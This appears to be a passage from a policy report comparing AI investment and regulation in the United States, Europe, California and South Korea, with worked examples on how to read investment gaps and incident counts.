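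### Investment and models in Europe and the United States

The United States was already far ahead of Europe in private AI investment when the European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021. Stanford University's *AI Index* put 2020 investment at $23.6 billion in the United States and $1.9 billion in Britain. Britain ranked third in the world, so every EU country had less. The Act therefore didn't create the gap, though it could widen it or keep it from closing.

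The *AI Index* also counts notable AI models, listing 61 from the United States and 21 from the EU for 2023, then 40 from the United States and three from Europe for 2024. Europe's count fell as the Act was becoming law, but before the duties on general-purpose models had started. The count also depends on which models researchers consider notable and when they add them to the list. Rising training costs may also have hurt European developers more, because they had less money.

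A fair comparison of American and European investment is based on how the gap between them changed. Suppose that after a European law passes, American investment rises from $80 billion to $160 billion and European investment rises from $10 billion to $15 billion. The gap grows from $70 billion to $145 billion. If European investment had also doubled, it would have reached $20 billion, so by this comparison the law could account for at most $5 billion of the gap.

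Even that figure may be wrong. Suppose two American companies account for $10 billion of the first American total and $80 billion of the second. Investment in the rest of the American industry would have grown by only 14%, from $70 billion to $80 billion, compared with 50% in Europe. Those two companies would then account for America's entire lead in growth, and the law may have had nothing to do with their success.

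*California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) cites a report that California attracted $366 billion in AI-related venture capital in 2026, half of it linked to OpenAI and Anthropic. This was the first year of SB 53. The law shouldn't get credit for the boom, but the figure weighs against the prediction that a disclosure law would drive investors out of California. Investors might have put in slightly more without SB 53, but even a difference of a few billion dollars would be undetectable in a total that large.

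### South Korea's first ten months

South Korea's AI Basic Act has given little evidence about frontier regulation so far. When it took effect, officials acknowledged that no model yet met all the criteria for its heaviest safety duties. The grace period on fines is also still running, so the law's first ten months can't prove that those duties are harmless or that they work.

The clearest early effect on companies was uncertainty. In a December 2025 survey by the Startup Alliance, a Korean start-up organisation, about 98% of AI start-ups said they hadn't fully prepared for the act. The survey didn't measure lost sales or cancelled products, and it mostly concerned duties on ordinary AI services. A frontier law limited to very large models would have exempted nearly all of those companies.

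Korea also had a voluntary framework before it had a binding law. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists one published in 2024 by the cloud business of Naver, a large Korean internet company. As with the American frameworks, the act explains Naver's framework only if the company was preparing for a law it expected.

### Harms and benefits that nobody can see yet

In February 2026, Wiener said it was too soon to judge SB 53, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'* (2026). By December, some predictions were easier to assess. As supporters had hoped, developers had published plans that people could compare with their conduct, and the Midas Project made such a comparison within weeks. Critics were right that a company could argue its way around its own wording. Supporters had also hoped that the state would hear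 promptly about dangerous accidents, but in the most prominent case it did not.

Other predictions remain unresolved because the people involved have reason to keep quiet. Public records may not show when a safety researcher moves from useful work to compliance, or when an employee uses a whistleblower channel and persuades managers to fix a fault. Developers send regular summaries of their internal risks to California's emergency office, not to the public, so the law could be making companies more careful in ways that outsiders can't observe.

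From 2027, California must publish yearly summaries that combine and anonymize incident and whistleblower reports, according to ObjectSecurity. Readers could easily misinterpret these summaries. Suppose the first counts 12 incidents and the next counts 30. If people used frontier models three times as much in the second year, incidents per use fell by a sixth. The count could also rise because companies had become better at noticing incidents. To tell these explanations apart, readers would need figures on how much people use the models and how long developers take to discover each fault. Developers could supply both without revealing trade secrets.
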